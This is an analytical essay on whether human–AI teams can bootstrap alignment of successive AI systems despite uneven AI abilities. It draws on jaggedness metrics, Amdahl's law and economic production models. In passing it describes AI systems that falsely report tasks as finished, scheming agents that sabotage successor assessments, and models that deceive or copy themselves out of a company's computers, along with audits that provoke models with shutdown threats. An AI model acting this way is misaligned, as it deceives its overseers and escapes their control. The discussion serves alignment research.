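# Human–AI research teams and the alignment of more capable AI: can human judgment fill the gaps in uneven AI abilities?

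## Uneven AI abilities and the plan to have AI help align its successors

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. By the standard in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an aligned system genuinely tries to do what its instructions ask, while a misaligned one might stop early and report the job as finished.

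Researchers today can still read and judge most of what a model writes. That gets harder as models surpass them, and nobody has yet shown how to align a system far more capable than people. One plan for doing so is *alignment bootstrapping*, in which researchers use current AI to help align the next, more capable AI, then repeat the step with the new system as the helper. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, described a version in which a roughly human-level automated researcher works out how to align superintelligence. But AI systems develop unevenly, far exceeding people at some parts of research and falling well short at others, and there is disagreement about whether the plan can work with such uneven abilities.

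### The bootstrapping loop

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a loop. Many copies of one AI system, Agent N, work with human researchers on techniques for aligning its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce an *overall safety assessment*, which is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely it is that Agent N+1 is safe. The paper defines safe as "not scheming", meaning that the system does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. People hand over more of the research with each cycle.

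The loop has to start with an Agent 0 that does not scheme, because a scheming one could sabotage everything after it. The steps must also be small, in the hope that Agent N and the people working with it can do the research needed to align Agent N+1. A mistake at any step carries forward, because a wrongly approved system helps write the next assessment.

### Jagged capability profiles

AI systems have a *jagged capability profile*, an uneven set of abilities that is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, so there is no single measure of whether Agent N is clever enough yet. The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues, which reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked unaided, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short course in prompting it.

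About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market, a job split into 18 tasks. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and got much higher marks from human graders. The other half advised a chief executive on which brand had the most room to grow, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. The correct brand was chosen by 84.5% of those without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the prompting course. But the average coherence rating of their recommendations rose from 5.86 without AI to 6.90 with GPT-4 and 7.33 with GPT-4 and the course.

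GPT-4 is long out of date, and the experimenters designed the brand task to make the model fail. The result is therefore weak evidence about how common such tasks are. But it is still true that an AI can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks about equally hard to an experienced professional.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) later proposed a way to measure this unevenness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind. They compare a model with people task by task. For each task they calculate z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is the model's score, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation, and they cap z at some limit such as 3 in either direction. The set of z-scores is the jaggedness profile, and its standard deviation is the jaggedness index, J.

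The worked example uses two tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against an average of 6.24 for the human contestants, which gives z = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which gives z = −1.02. Together, these z-scores give J = 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, and J fell to 0.91, mostly because the newer model did much better on the puzzles.

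A low J means a system's abilities are even, but they can still be poor, since a model equally bad at everything scores zero. Because of the cap, an ability ten standard deviations above the human average counts the same as one three above it. As a single number, J also doesn't show where the gaps are, which is what anyone dividing up research work most needs to know.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, label benchmark questions by how heavily each draws on 18 basic capabilities, such as working memory. They then infer from a system's successes and failures how much of each capability it has. They compare this to knowing the height a high jumper can clear, which predicts the next jump better than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past bars. Across six AI systems, they found more variation between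 capabilities than between model families. This suggests, though six systems is not many, that a second AI model may do little to cover the first one's gaps. They also argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one with unpredictable failures. In the brand task, for example, the consultants using AI could have supplied the missing judgment, as most of the unaided group did, but they didn't know it was missing.

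Current systems are still uneven, even between tasks that sound nearly the same. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on a set of Claude agents that had to find better ways for a strong model to learn from a weaker one. Each method was scored by the share of the performance gap between the two models that it recovered. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days, and the agents reached 97% after five further days. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a test in which frontier models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both tasks asked for a new training method and scored the result, although a published breakthrough is a higher bar than a week's work by two people. Still, few people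 would have guessed the size of the difference from the task descriptions.

Training partly explains why the gaps exist and partly determines whether they will close. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), points out that reinforcement learning makes models very good at work with a clear reward signal, such as mathematics and code, but that much other work has no such signal. Toner expects large differences to continue for some time, but grants that AI may eventually surpass people at most things. Some gaps close quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game with a clear win or loss, to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

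### One alignment project, step by step

Two distinctions help locate the gaps in AI's research abilities. The first is between execution and judgment. *Execution* is the specified part of the work, such as writing code, running experiments and searching the literature. *Research judgment* is choosing questions and deciding what a result shows and whether the evidence is sufficient. The second distinction, which Bowkis and colleagues take from Leike, concerns how easily anyone can tell good work from bad. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a *fuzzy task* lacks them, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Execution tasks tend to be crisp and judgment tasks fuzzy, though not always.

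For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior. One was deception, which the paper defines as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. The table follows the deception project from the choice of problem onward. Its last row goes beyond the study to the decision that the bootstrapping loop would need.

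| Step | What it involves | Kind of work | Crisp or fuzzy | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Pick deception from the many ways a model can misbehave | Judgment | Fuzzy | People |
| Choose the measures | Find tests that stand in for deception, and keep one hidden from the agents | Judgment | Fuzzy | People |
| Survey earlier work | Compile a shared review of known methods | Execution | Mostly crisp | AI |
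| Propose a method | Rank several candidates and write up the best before seeing any result | Judgment | Fuzzy, though a score soon follows | AI |
| Write code and train | Retrain the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU | Execution | Crisp | AI |
| Check for cheating | Read the code for forbidden data and for mismatches with the write-up | Mostly execution | Crisp rules, fuzzy at the edges | AI |
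| Score the result | Compute the improvement on each test and check that general ability has not dropped | Execution | Crisp | Software |
| Interpret the score | Decide whether the model is really less deceptive | Judgment | Fuzzy | People, with AI audits as evidence |
| Decide on the next system | Judge whether all the evidence together justifies deployment | Judgment | Fuzzy | People |

The middle of the project is crisp because people did the fuzzy work of settling on tests for deception at the start. An agent could then try a method, get a score and try again for up to 48 hours. Proposing a method is also the one clear case here of AI taking over research judgment. A human researcher needs good taste in ideas because trying each one takes weeks. Here a bad idea took half an hour on one GPU, so the agents could try many of them.

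More retries would not settle the last two rows. Chen and colleagues gathered good evidence for their interpretation, since the fixes also worked on the hidden test and on larger models. But the deception experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and someone still has to decide what a fix for that model implies about a frontier system under untested pressures. Some fuzzy tasks of this sort are also *hard to supervise*, meaning that human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

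The split in the table already describes much of the work of Anthropic's alignment team. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after Leike joined the company, reports that Claude writes almost all of the team's research code and does most of the reading of model transcripts. Decisions that depend on taste take up only a very small fraction of the team's time. One reader of the post objected that fuzzy judgment is not separate from the other work, because an agent writing a codebase makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which odd pattern to flag, and nobody has time to check them all. If that is right, the tasks in the "crisp" rows are less crisp than they look, and people have handed over more judgment than they realize.

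*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents perform when people leave the judgment steps altogether. Each agent received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and $3,000 of model usage. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but they abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and left more than half the budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized their work, they added caveats instead of changing course. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. These graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own answers in mind, and two papers are a small sample. A repeat of one project with a different model failed in much the same ways.

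### Whether the loop has to wait

Current AI can carry out most of an alignment project and still make mistakes in the parts that determine whether the project has any value. Does the plan to have AI help align its successors have to wait for an AI that matches a human researcher at everything?

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) divides the work of a frontier AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI, a research institute, acknowledges that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up dramatically. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading current models averaged 65% on the institute's own work, including designing graphics and planning research projects,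 when graded by the standards the institute applies to its staff.

The alternative to waiting is a *human–AI research team*, in which people and AI agents share one research program and each task goes to whoever does it better. Two claims about such teams are easily confused. The *weak claim* is that they speed up alignment research. The *strong claim* is that they speed it up enough, and reliably enough, to align the next, stronger system. A tool that halves the time it takes to run an experiment supports the weak claim but may provide almost no support for the strong one.

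How much AI help is enough for alignment research depends on how much the same agents speed up the work of making AI more capable. Bowkis and colleagues note that capabilities research usually has something easy to measure, while alignment researchers must rely on indirect signs of how a deployed model would behave. AI might therefore speed up capabilities research more. The help must also be reliable, because a team that wrongly believes it has found a solution will deploy the next system, while a team that knows it has failed can hold it back.

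The word "complementary" is also ambiguous here, with two nearly opposite uses. Economists call two inputs *gross complements* when they substitute poorly for each other, meaning that the *elasticity of substitution* between them is below 1. If every finding takes ten experiments and one day of a researcher's judgment, then once experiments are plentiful, running a hundred times more of them still yields one finding per researcher per day. Calling AI and human judgment complementary in this sense describes a bottleneck. People who study human–AI teams use the word for an advantage, which is that the members' different strengths can let the team outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. They call this result *synergy*. It is a stricter standard than *augmentation*, which only requires the team to outperform the human alone. The consultancy experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked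 by itself, so its gains on the shoe tasks show augmentation but can't establish whether there was synergy.

Both senses can apply to the same team. Morris and colleagues suggest that an AI with uneven abilities could be a good partner in AI research even if it remains poor at coming up with ideas, because much of the work is engineering. They add that the gain depends on whether the AI is good at the tasks that limit progress.

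There are four main views on whether teams of people and AI can do the work of aligning successive AI systems. The most hopeful is that they can, because people cover the tasks that AI does badly, so large gains arrive well before AI can do everything. Skeptics about speed reply that the slowest skill limits progress, and that experiments will become so easy to run that the few people able to interpret them will fall behind. Others worry that human judgment is itself too unreliable to fill the gap, because the tasks left to people include ones on which they make errors that nobody catches. And some expect AI to acquire the missing skills so soon that these teams will matter mainly for what they get done before then.

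## The view that mixed teams are enough

The hopeful view is a *complementarity model* of research, in which people fill in where AI is weak. Leike described an early version in the 2023 AXRP interview, pointing out that AI systems have a different mix of skills from people. Language models at the time were far better than people at translation and recalling facts, but worse at arithmetic. Leike therefore expected AI to take over one kind of task after another from everyone on the alignment team, rather than replace team members one by one. The researchers would concentrate on the remaining tasks.

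Most of the gain from automating research comes near the end of the process. Leike wanted AI to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks, because the same people could then do a hundred or a thousand times as much research. Automating half of the tasks would only double it. Some tasks were ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments, which Leike expected the rest of the industry to automate anyway. Others were vaguer and specific to alignment, such as working out which experiments would help people supervise AI better, or what to do next after finishing a paper. Leike saw automating these as the alignment team's own job. The plan was therefore to hand research judgment over to AI eventually, though Leike wanted people to stay involved and keep track of what the AI was broadly trying to do.

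Leike argued that people could cope with so much output because judging research is easier than producing it. A researcher can often recognize a good idea in a paper without being able to come up with it. He thought alignment research would already go faster if people only evaluated it.

### What Claude had taken over by 2026

In 2023 this was still a forecast. Leike's team had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough to help much. By January 2026, when Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, Claude was writing Anthropic's research code, reading transcripts, and auditing other models for misbehavior. It could also carry out standard procedures, such as fine-tuning a model or running a set of tests, mostly by itself. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had been able to pass the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas.

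Judgment calls fill so little of a researcher's time because choosing an experiment might take an hour, while building it, running it and reading the results can take weeks. But the small share that Leike reports comes from a team whose engineering still took time. If AI does the engineering in an afternoon, researchers will have many more experiments to choose and interpret, and that will become most of the job.

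A footnote to the essay describes an informal poll of alignment managers around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output rises in proportion to staff, a manager who would give up a quarter thinks that three people with the tools do the work of four without them. That is an *uplift*, the factor by which AI help speeds up work, of about 1.33x. Giving up a tenth implies about 1.11x. Leike doesn't say how many managers answered, and the models have improved a lot since. Still, the managers' team had already handed over almost all of its coding, and the uplift implied by their answers was far below tenfold.

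Leike's goal in the essay is still an AI that is as good at alignment research as the people on the team, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Leike treats the mixed team as a fallback and doesn't claim that it is enough, only that automated engineering would still let researchers get much more done if the harder judgments prove hard to automate.

### Working around poor taste

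Leike's essay suggests four ways to compensate for AI's poor research taste, and researchers have tried versions of most of them.

One approach is to train models on examples of good taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much taste models already have. Ten safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The resulting benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair the model has to pick the proposal that a researcher preferred. Human experts would pick the same one an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and every other model's score was consistent with guessing.

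Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. The models often derived crude rules from the examples, like checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to favor. Leike's suggestion could still work, because training on examples is different from putting them in a prompt. Getting the examples may be the harder problem. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Going by the study's schedule, the rating and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final benchmark.

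Leike also suggests letting AI try many ideas, including ones a researcher with better taste would skip, and then filtering the results. Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar approach in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering). Greenblatt built a system to automate small safety projects with Claude. The biggest obstacle was poor judgment, because the AI made bad choices or thought something was good when it wasn't. Greenblatt often got around this by having the AI do the project much more thoroughly, which meant a lot of extra low-value work. On relatively straightforward projects, the system could then complete work that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks.

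This takes a lot of time when each attempt is slow. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, estimated that better tools alone could make one project 3 to 5 times faster than it had been a year earlier. The team had spent most of its time testing variations of a method on toy models and checking the metrics, and AI agents could do several rounds of that without help. Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved on to real models, where experiments took over three hours instead of less than one and the metrics were harder to interpret, so it had to think hard about which variations to try. Both figures were one person's guesses, but AI hadn't got worse between them, and the project had reached a stage where research taste mattered more.

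Filtering also requires a way to tell which results are good. Leike suggests having AI replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication would expose a lucky result, but a flawed test would give the same wrong answer every time. One critic of the essay also objects that closely related models may all make the same mistake.

The most ambitious suggestion is to make progress measurable. For example, Anthropic uses automated audits in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, perhaps by telling it that it is about to be shut down. A third model then judges the transcript. Leike calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far, and reports that Claude's results improved greatly during 2025. For research with no natural score, people could write a marking scheme, let the AI optimize against it, and revise the scheme until it is hard to cheat.

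In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied this idea with the Claude agents that recovered 97% of a performance gap. They want to hand well-specified problems to AI so that people have more time for the vaguer and riskier ones. They also expect the main bottleneck to shift from proposing and running experiments to designing good tests. But when they tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training, they found no clear improvement. In a post that April, Leike (2026) acknowledged that most alignment research isn't crisp and takes taste to evaluate, but hoped that progress on learning from weaker supervisors would let the agents move on to fuzzier problems.

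### Seeing the whole picture

Leike proposed giving AI small, self-contained tasks, so that it wouldn't need long-term goals of its own. One example was to look at some results and suggest what to do next. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Leike for AXRP, doubted that anyone could divide research up so neatly. He objected that even suggesting a next step requires understanding the whole problem, because the best step is the one that does most to solve it.

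Leike agreed, but thought that a prompt could supply the wider goals and context. Training also wouldn't have to wait years for a suggestion's results, because a person could say right away whether it looked better than anything they would have thought of. An AI trained on short steps like this might be less capable than one trained on final results. Leike found that acceptable because an automated researcher only has to be useful to the alignment team and doesn't have to compete in a market.

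This reply is only partly convincing. Quick human approval is a noisy training signal if researchers disagree as much as they did in the first round of ratings that Baig and colleagues collected. A prompt also doesn't keep an AI focused on the overall goal. Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that AIs working on very large software projects often lost sight of the bigger picture and made mistakes that were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project.

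Greenblatt expected that 15 minutes of tips from a person every day or so would help the AI a lot, although the AIs weren't very good at taking advice. This is also an argument for mixed teams, because if so little human attention can correct a day of AI work, people don't need to hand over judgment about the project as a whole.

Kees and Janus (2023), in *Cyborgism*, wanted people to direct the research permanently. They opposed building autonomous research agents, partly because any progress on those also brings dangerous agents closer. They preferred base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. A base model easily drifts off topic, but it can draw on wide knowledge and produce surprising ideas. With a tool called Loom, a researcher could have the model continue a text in many ways at once, and keep full control of the direction by following the promising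 branches and cutting the rest.

Kees and Janus admitted that their evidence was mostly anecdotal and that capabilities researchers could use the same methods. AI companies have since built the agents that Kees and Janus warned about. Their proposal also assumed that AI was bad at pursuing goals, which no longer fits systems that can work on a research problem for days.

### From faster research to a safe successor

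Everything so far mainly supports the weak claim. The strong claim depends on further assumptions about what the next system is like, whether its helpers are safe and how fast the work goes.

Leike comes closer to the view that mixed teams are enough, but for an easier target. In *Alignment is not solved*, the team only has to align a human-level AI researcher, and its members can check the AI's work because it is in their own field. Leike also expects such an AI to emerge through many small improvements to existing models, which would give people time to adapt their safeguards. Uneven abilities make this less reassuring. If judgment is the last skill to reach human level, the AI will by then be far better than people at coding and perhaps mathematics, and they may not be able to follow those parts of its work.

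In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly aims to automate alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He would automate experimental research first, then use a huge amount of it to help automate conceptual research safely. Like Leike, he treats a mixed team as a stage on the way to an automated researcher.

The AI also has to be safe enough to use during that stage. The blog *Astral Codex Ten* called Leike's plan the best hope, but pointed out that it assumes a "golden middle" where AIs are simple enough to align fully and smart enough to do useful research. Filan had raised a related worry in the AXRP interview, that a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan ahead and understand misalignment very well, and an AI that can do all this sounds dangerous. Leike answered that nobody knows in which order AI will acquire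 these skills, and proposed comparing how well a model can deceive people or copy itself out of a company's computers with how much it helps with research.

Mixed teams have an advantage over full automation because the AI needs fewer of the worrying abilities if people do the planning and supply the ideas. A model with uneven abilities could be very useful in the laboratory while still being bad at deception or escape. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes how such a team might work. People would design a procedure, such as a way of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and thousands of agents would carry it out. Developers would prepare these procedures in advance so that, as soon as a new model was ready, they could put it to work on the safety of its successor. The post expresses much more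 skepticism about AI generating and testing new research ideas.

The remaining assumption is that mixed teams can work fast enough to keep up with capabilities research. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith imagines huge numbers of AIs pushing capabilities forward while safety research waits for slow humans. Developers would then have to restrain capabilities work severely, unless the safety problem turned out to be easy. Leike argued in 2023 that alignment would gain more from automation than capabilities research would, because it is the smaller field. That is true if each field receives the same number of AI researchers, but if AI multiplies everyone's output by the same factor, alignment stays proportionally just as far behind.

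Greenblatt's article for Redwood Research gives a reason to expect large gains from AI with mediocre research taste, but the argument is about capabilities research. Greenblatt believes that much of the progress in that field comes from fairly uninteresting work that needs few new ideas, so AIs that did engineering very fast would speed it up a lot, even if people still had to supply the ideas and some of the taste.

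## The view that the slowest skill sets the pace

If people still have to supply the ideas and some of the taste, the time they need limits how much faster a project can go, however good the AI gets at everything else. This is the *weakest-link model* of research, in which the task that improves least limits total output. People who hold this view can agree that AI is already excellent at much of research, but they expect smaller gains from it because speeding up one step helps only until the team is waiting for another.

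### A project of 100 hours

Suppose a project takes one researcher 80 hours of execution and 20 hours of judgment. If AI makes execution ten times faster, the 80 hours shrink to 8 and the project takes 28 hours instead of 100, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if execution took no time, the 20 hours of judgment would remain, so speeding up execution alone can make the project at most 5 times as fast.

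Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning to machines that split a program among several processors. If p is the share of the time that doesn't speed up, and s is the factor by which the rest does, then

speedup = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

As s grows, the speedup approaches 1/p. That limit is 5x if humans do 20% of the work and 100x if they do 1%, which is why Leike wanted AI to do 99% of the tasks.

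The share p is a share of hours, not of tasks. An AI that can do 95 of 100 research tasks might leave people with far more than 5% of the hours if the other five are slow. The formula also implies that speeding up execution soon brings diminishing returns. Once execution is ten times faster, making it instantaneous would save only 8 more hours, while making judgment twice as fast would save 10.

Amdahl's law applies only if each project needs a fixed amount of judgment. Fast execution could reduce that amount, because a team can try ideas instead of thinking hard about which to try. It could also increase the amount, by producing more results for someone to interpret.

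### How far execution can replace judgment

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Let J be the amount of judgment that goes into a team's research and E the amount of execution, both set to 1 at the start. With the same 20:80 weights as before, output is

Y = (0.2·J^ρ + 0.8·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more execution makes up for less judgment. The table keeps judgment fixed at 1 and increases execution.

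| σ | Output with 10 times the execution | Output with unlimited execution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 0.3 | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 0.5 | 3.6x | 5x |
| 0.75 | 5.4x | 125x |
| 1 | 6.3x | No ceiling |
| 2 | 7.5x | No ceiling |

At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, so the figures are the same as before. At σ = 0.2, ten times as much execution yields almost as much as unlimited execution would.

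Output has a ceiling only when σ is below 1. In that case ρ is negative, so the execution term shrinks toward zero as E grows, and output approaches 0.2^(1/ρ), which doesn't depend on execution. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the execution term grows without limit. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes J^0.2 × E^0.8, which also has no ceiling.

A ceiling can also be too high to matter, and at σ = 0.9 it is nearly two million. The skeptics' argument therefore requires σ to be well below 1, and any single value for alignment research is a guess. In the deception experiments, agents could make up for mediocre taste by trying many methods, which suggests a high σ. The interpretability researcher, whose experiments were slower, could do much less of this. A thousand more runs of the same tests may contribute almost nothing when someone has to decide whether all the evidence justifies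 deploying a new system.

### When quality multiplies

Amdahl's law describes the speed of work, not its quality. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, the quality of the final product is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, even though the shuttle's other parts mostly worked.

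Suppose a project has ten tasks, and AI does nine of them at a quality of 0.99 and the tenth at 0.5. Multiplying these gives 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 0.46. Perfecting the nine good tasks would raise the result only to 0.50. But if a person does the tenth task at 0.9, the result rises to 0.82.

The same model therefore explains both the bottleneck and the value of the person who fills it. That value grows as the AI improves. If the AI did its nine tasks at only 0.9, the same person would raise the result from 0.19 to 0.35, a much smaller gain. Supporters of mixed teams believe something close to this. They and the skeptics can agree on the model and still disagree about whether there are enough people to do the tenth task well at the rate AI completes the other nine.

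The O-ring model is also relevant to how reliable the bootstrapping loop must be for the strong claim to hold. If each cycle has a 0.82 chance of going right, the chance that five in a row do is only 0.37.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to the model. Each worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among tasks, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes the payoff from automating the others, and a firm can't decide task by task what to automate. It may profit most from automating several tasks together or none of them, so adoption can come in jumps even if the machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can also rise under partial automation, because good work on the remaining bottleneck tasks becomes worth more.

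Radiology is an example. In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) recalled Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists and they earn more, which Jones explains by saying that they do more than read scans.

For the 100-hour project, refocusing means AI frees the researcher from 80 hours of execution. The researcher can spend those hours on the judgment for four more projects, which is where the 5x comes from, or spend all 100 hours on the judgment for one. More projects would support the weak claim about mixed teams. But a team that has to be right about whether a successor is safe may prefer to think five times as long about one project, which makes the work better but no faster.

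### Evidence from the wider economy

The most detailed attempt to measure weak links is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which covers the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, along with agriculture and four industries. It models production as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do, and assumes that σ between tasks is 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for choosing such a low σ. First, a review of many earlier estimates put the elasticity between capital and labor at about 0.3 on average, and newer studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits on σ because the estimates partly reflect businesses handing more tasks to machines. Second, the share of income that businesses pay for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power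 has grown enormously. The share should fall when an abundant input substitutes poorly for scarce ones, because the input's price falls faster than its quantity grows.

No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". By these estimates, machines did about a third of the private sector's tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

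Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any new tasks. The private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth, which is the growth that extra labor and equipment don't explain. If research works the same way, making AI even better at coding will matter less than getting it to do a task that people still do.

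These results depend heavily on the assumptions. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is at least 57%. If ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation is twice the true rate, the minimum difference between the rates at which machines and people improved falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti first consider a future in which AI becomes infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks. If those tasks were software, about 2% of the economy, output would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less at σ = 0.3. If they were all the cognitive work that a person could do remotely, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by 18% at σ = 0.3.

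They then let automation spread, with each new idea making further automation easier. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been at a constant 2%. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures come from a preliminary March 2026 draft. Jones showed faster growth in the May talk, where the highest rate marked on the chart for the computer-industry scenario was 13.0%, up from 9.6%. Jones and Tonetti released a new version of the paper in November.

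In the slower scenario, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether AI will eventually do every task or people will always have to do 3% of them. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls to the rate at which people improve in the second. Similarly, a research team could see years of steady speedups from automating the easier tasks without learning whether AI could ever do the last ones.

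Critics of this work reply that the bottlenecks will vanish once AI is general. In the past, engineers had to build a different machine for each task, which left a long list of tasks that nobody had yet automated or knew how to. An AI that can learn almost any task could clear that list quickly, and then it would no longer matter how poorly machine work substitutes for human work. Jones and Tonetti's model also implies this, since growth explodes once AI has taken over the last weak link. So the disagreement is mostly about when that will happen, and whether data that end in 2023 are much use for predicting it.

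A blog post from March 2026, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes more specific objections. In the model, ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but businesses have strong reasons to direct research at their bottlenecks. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI improving itself. It assigns each task to either a person or a machine, so it leaves out AI that makes a person better at a bottleneck task, which is how many people use AI now. The post proposes several extensions but concedes that suggesting them is much easier than building them.

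Even if labor stops holding back automation, growth could also be lower than optimists expect. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They show that this can easily lead to explosive growth in a textbook model, because machines replace the labor that would otherwise be scarce. But for that to happen, AI would have to spread across the whole economy, people would have to keep spending on what it produces, and firms would have to find buyers and keep investing. Moll and Imas think 4–5% a year is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years than anything above 10%, and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

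Much of this doesn't apply to an alignment team, which doesn't need robots or buyers for its findings. The economic forecasts may therefore understate how quickly AI can transform research. But a team that needs slow human judgment faces the same mathematical ceiling as an economy that needs slow human labor. As Jones writes in the essay version of the talk, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

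### Where alignment research gets stuck

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides alignment research into four kinds of work and estimates how soon AI will take over each.

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical execution | Run a standard set of tests on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6–12 months |
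| Open-ended technical work | Design a new test for flattery or hidden messages | People can delegate open-ended experimental work by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle |
| Formalization | Define deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | AI helps with brainstorming, perhaps doubling output, with no sudden change within 18 months |
| Conceptual and strategic judgment | Decide which threats the field should work on | AI helps a little, and this is probably the last work it takes over |

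The forecast for open-ended work is the middle of Africa's three, and it assumes that the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling about every 129 days. Africa expects AI to take over a task sooner when the task is easy to specify and check, gives quick feedback, has plenty of training data and requires knowledge of only a few fields. Formalization meets most of these conditions poorly. An AI can suggest twenty definitions of deceptive alignment, but someone has to judge which one captures the actual worry, and experiments may not reveal a wrong choice.

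According to Africa, this makes formalization the main bottleneck, and three of the five research agendas under consideration explicitly lack the right precise questions. In the 100-hour project, if AI doubled the speed of all the judgment without automating any of it, the ceiling would rise from 5x to 10x.

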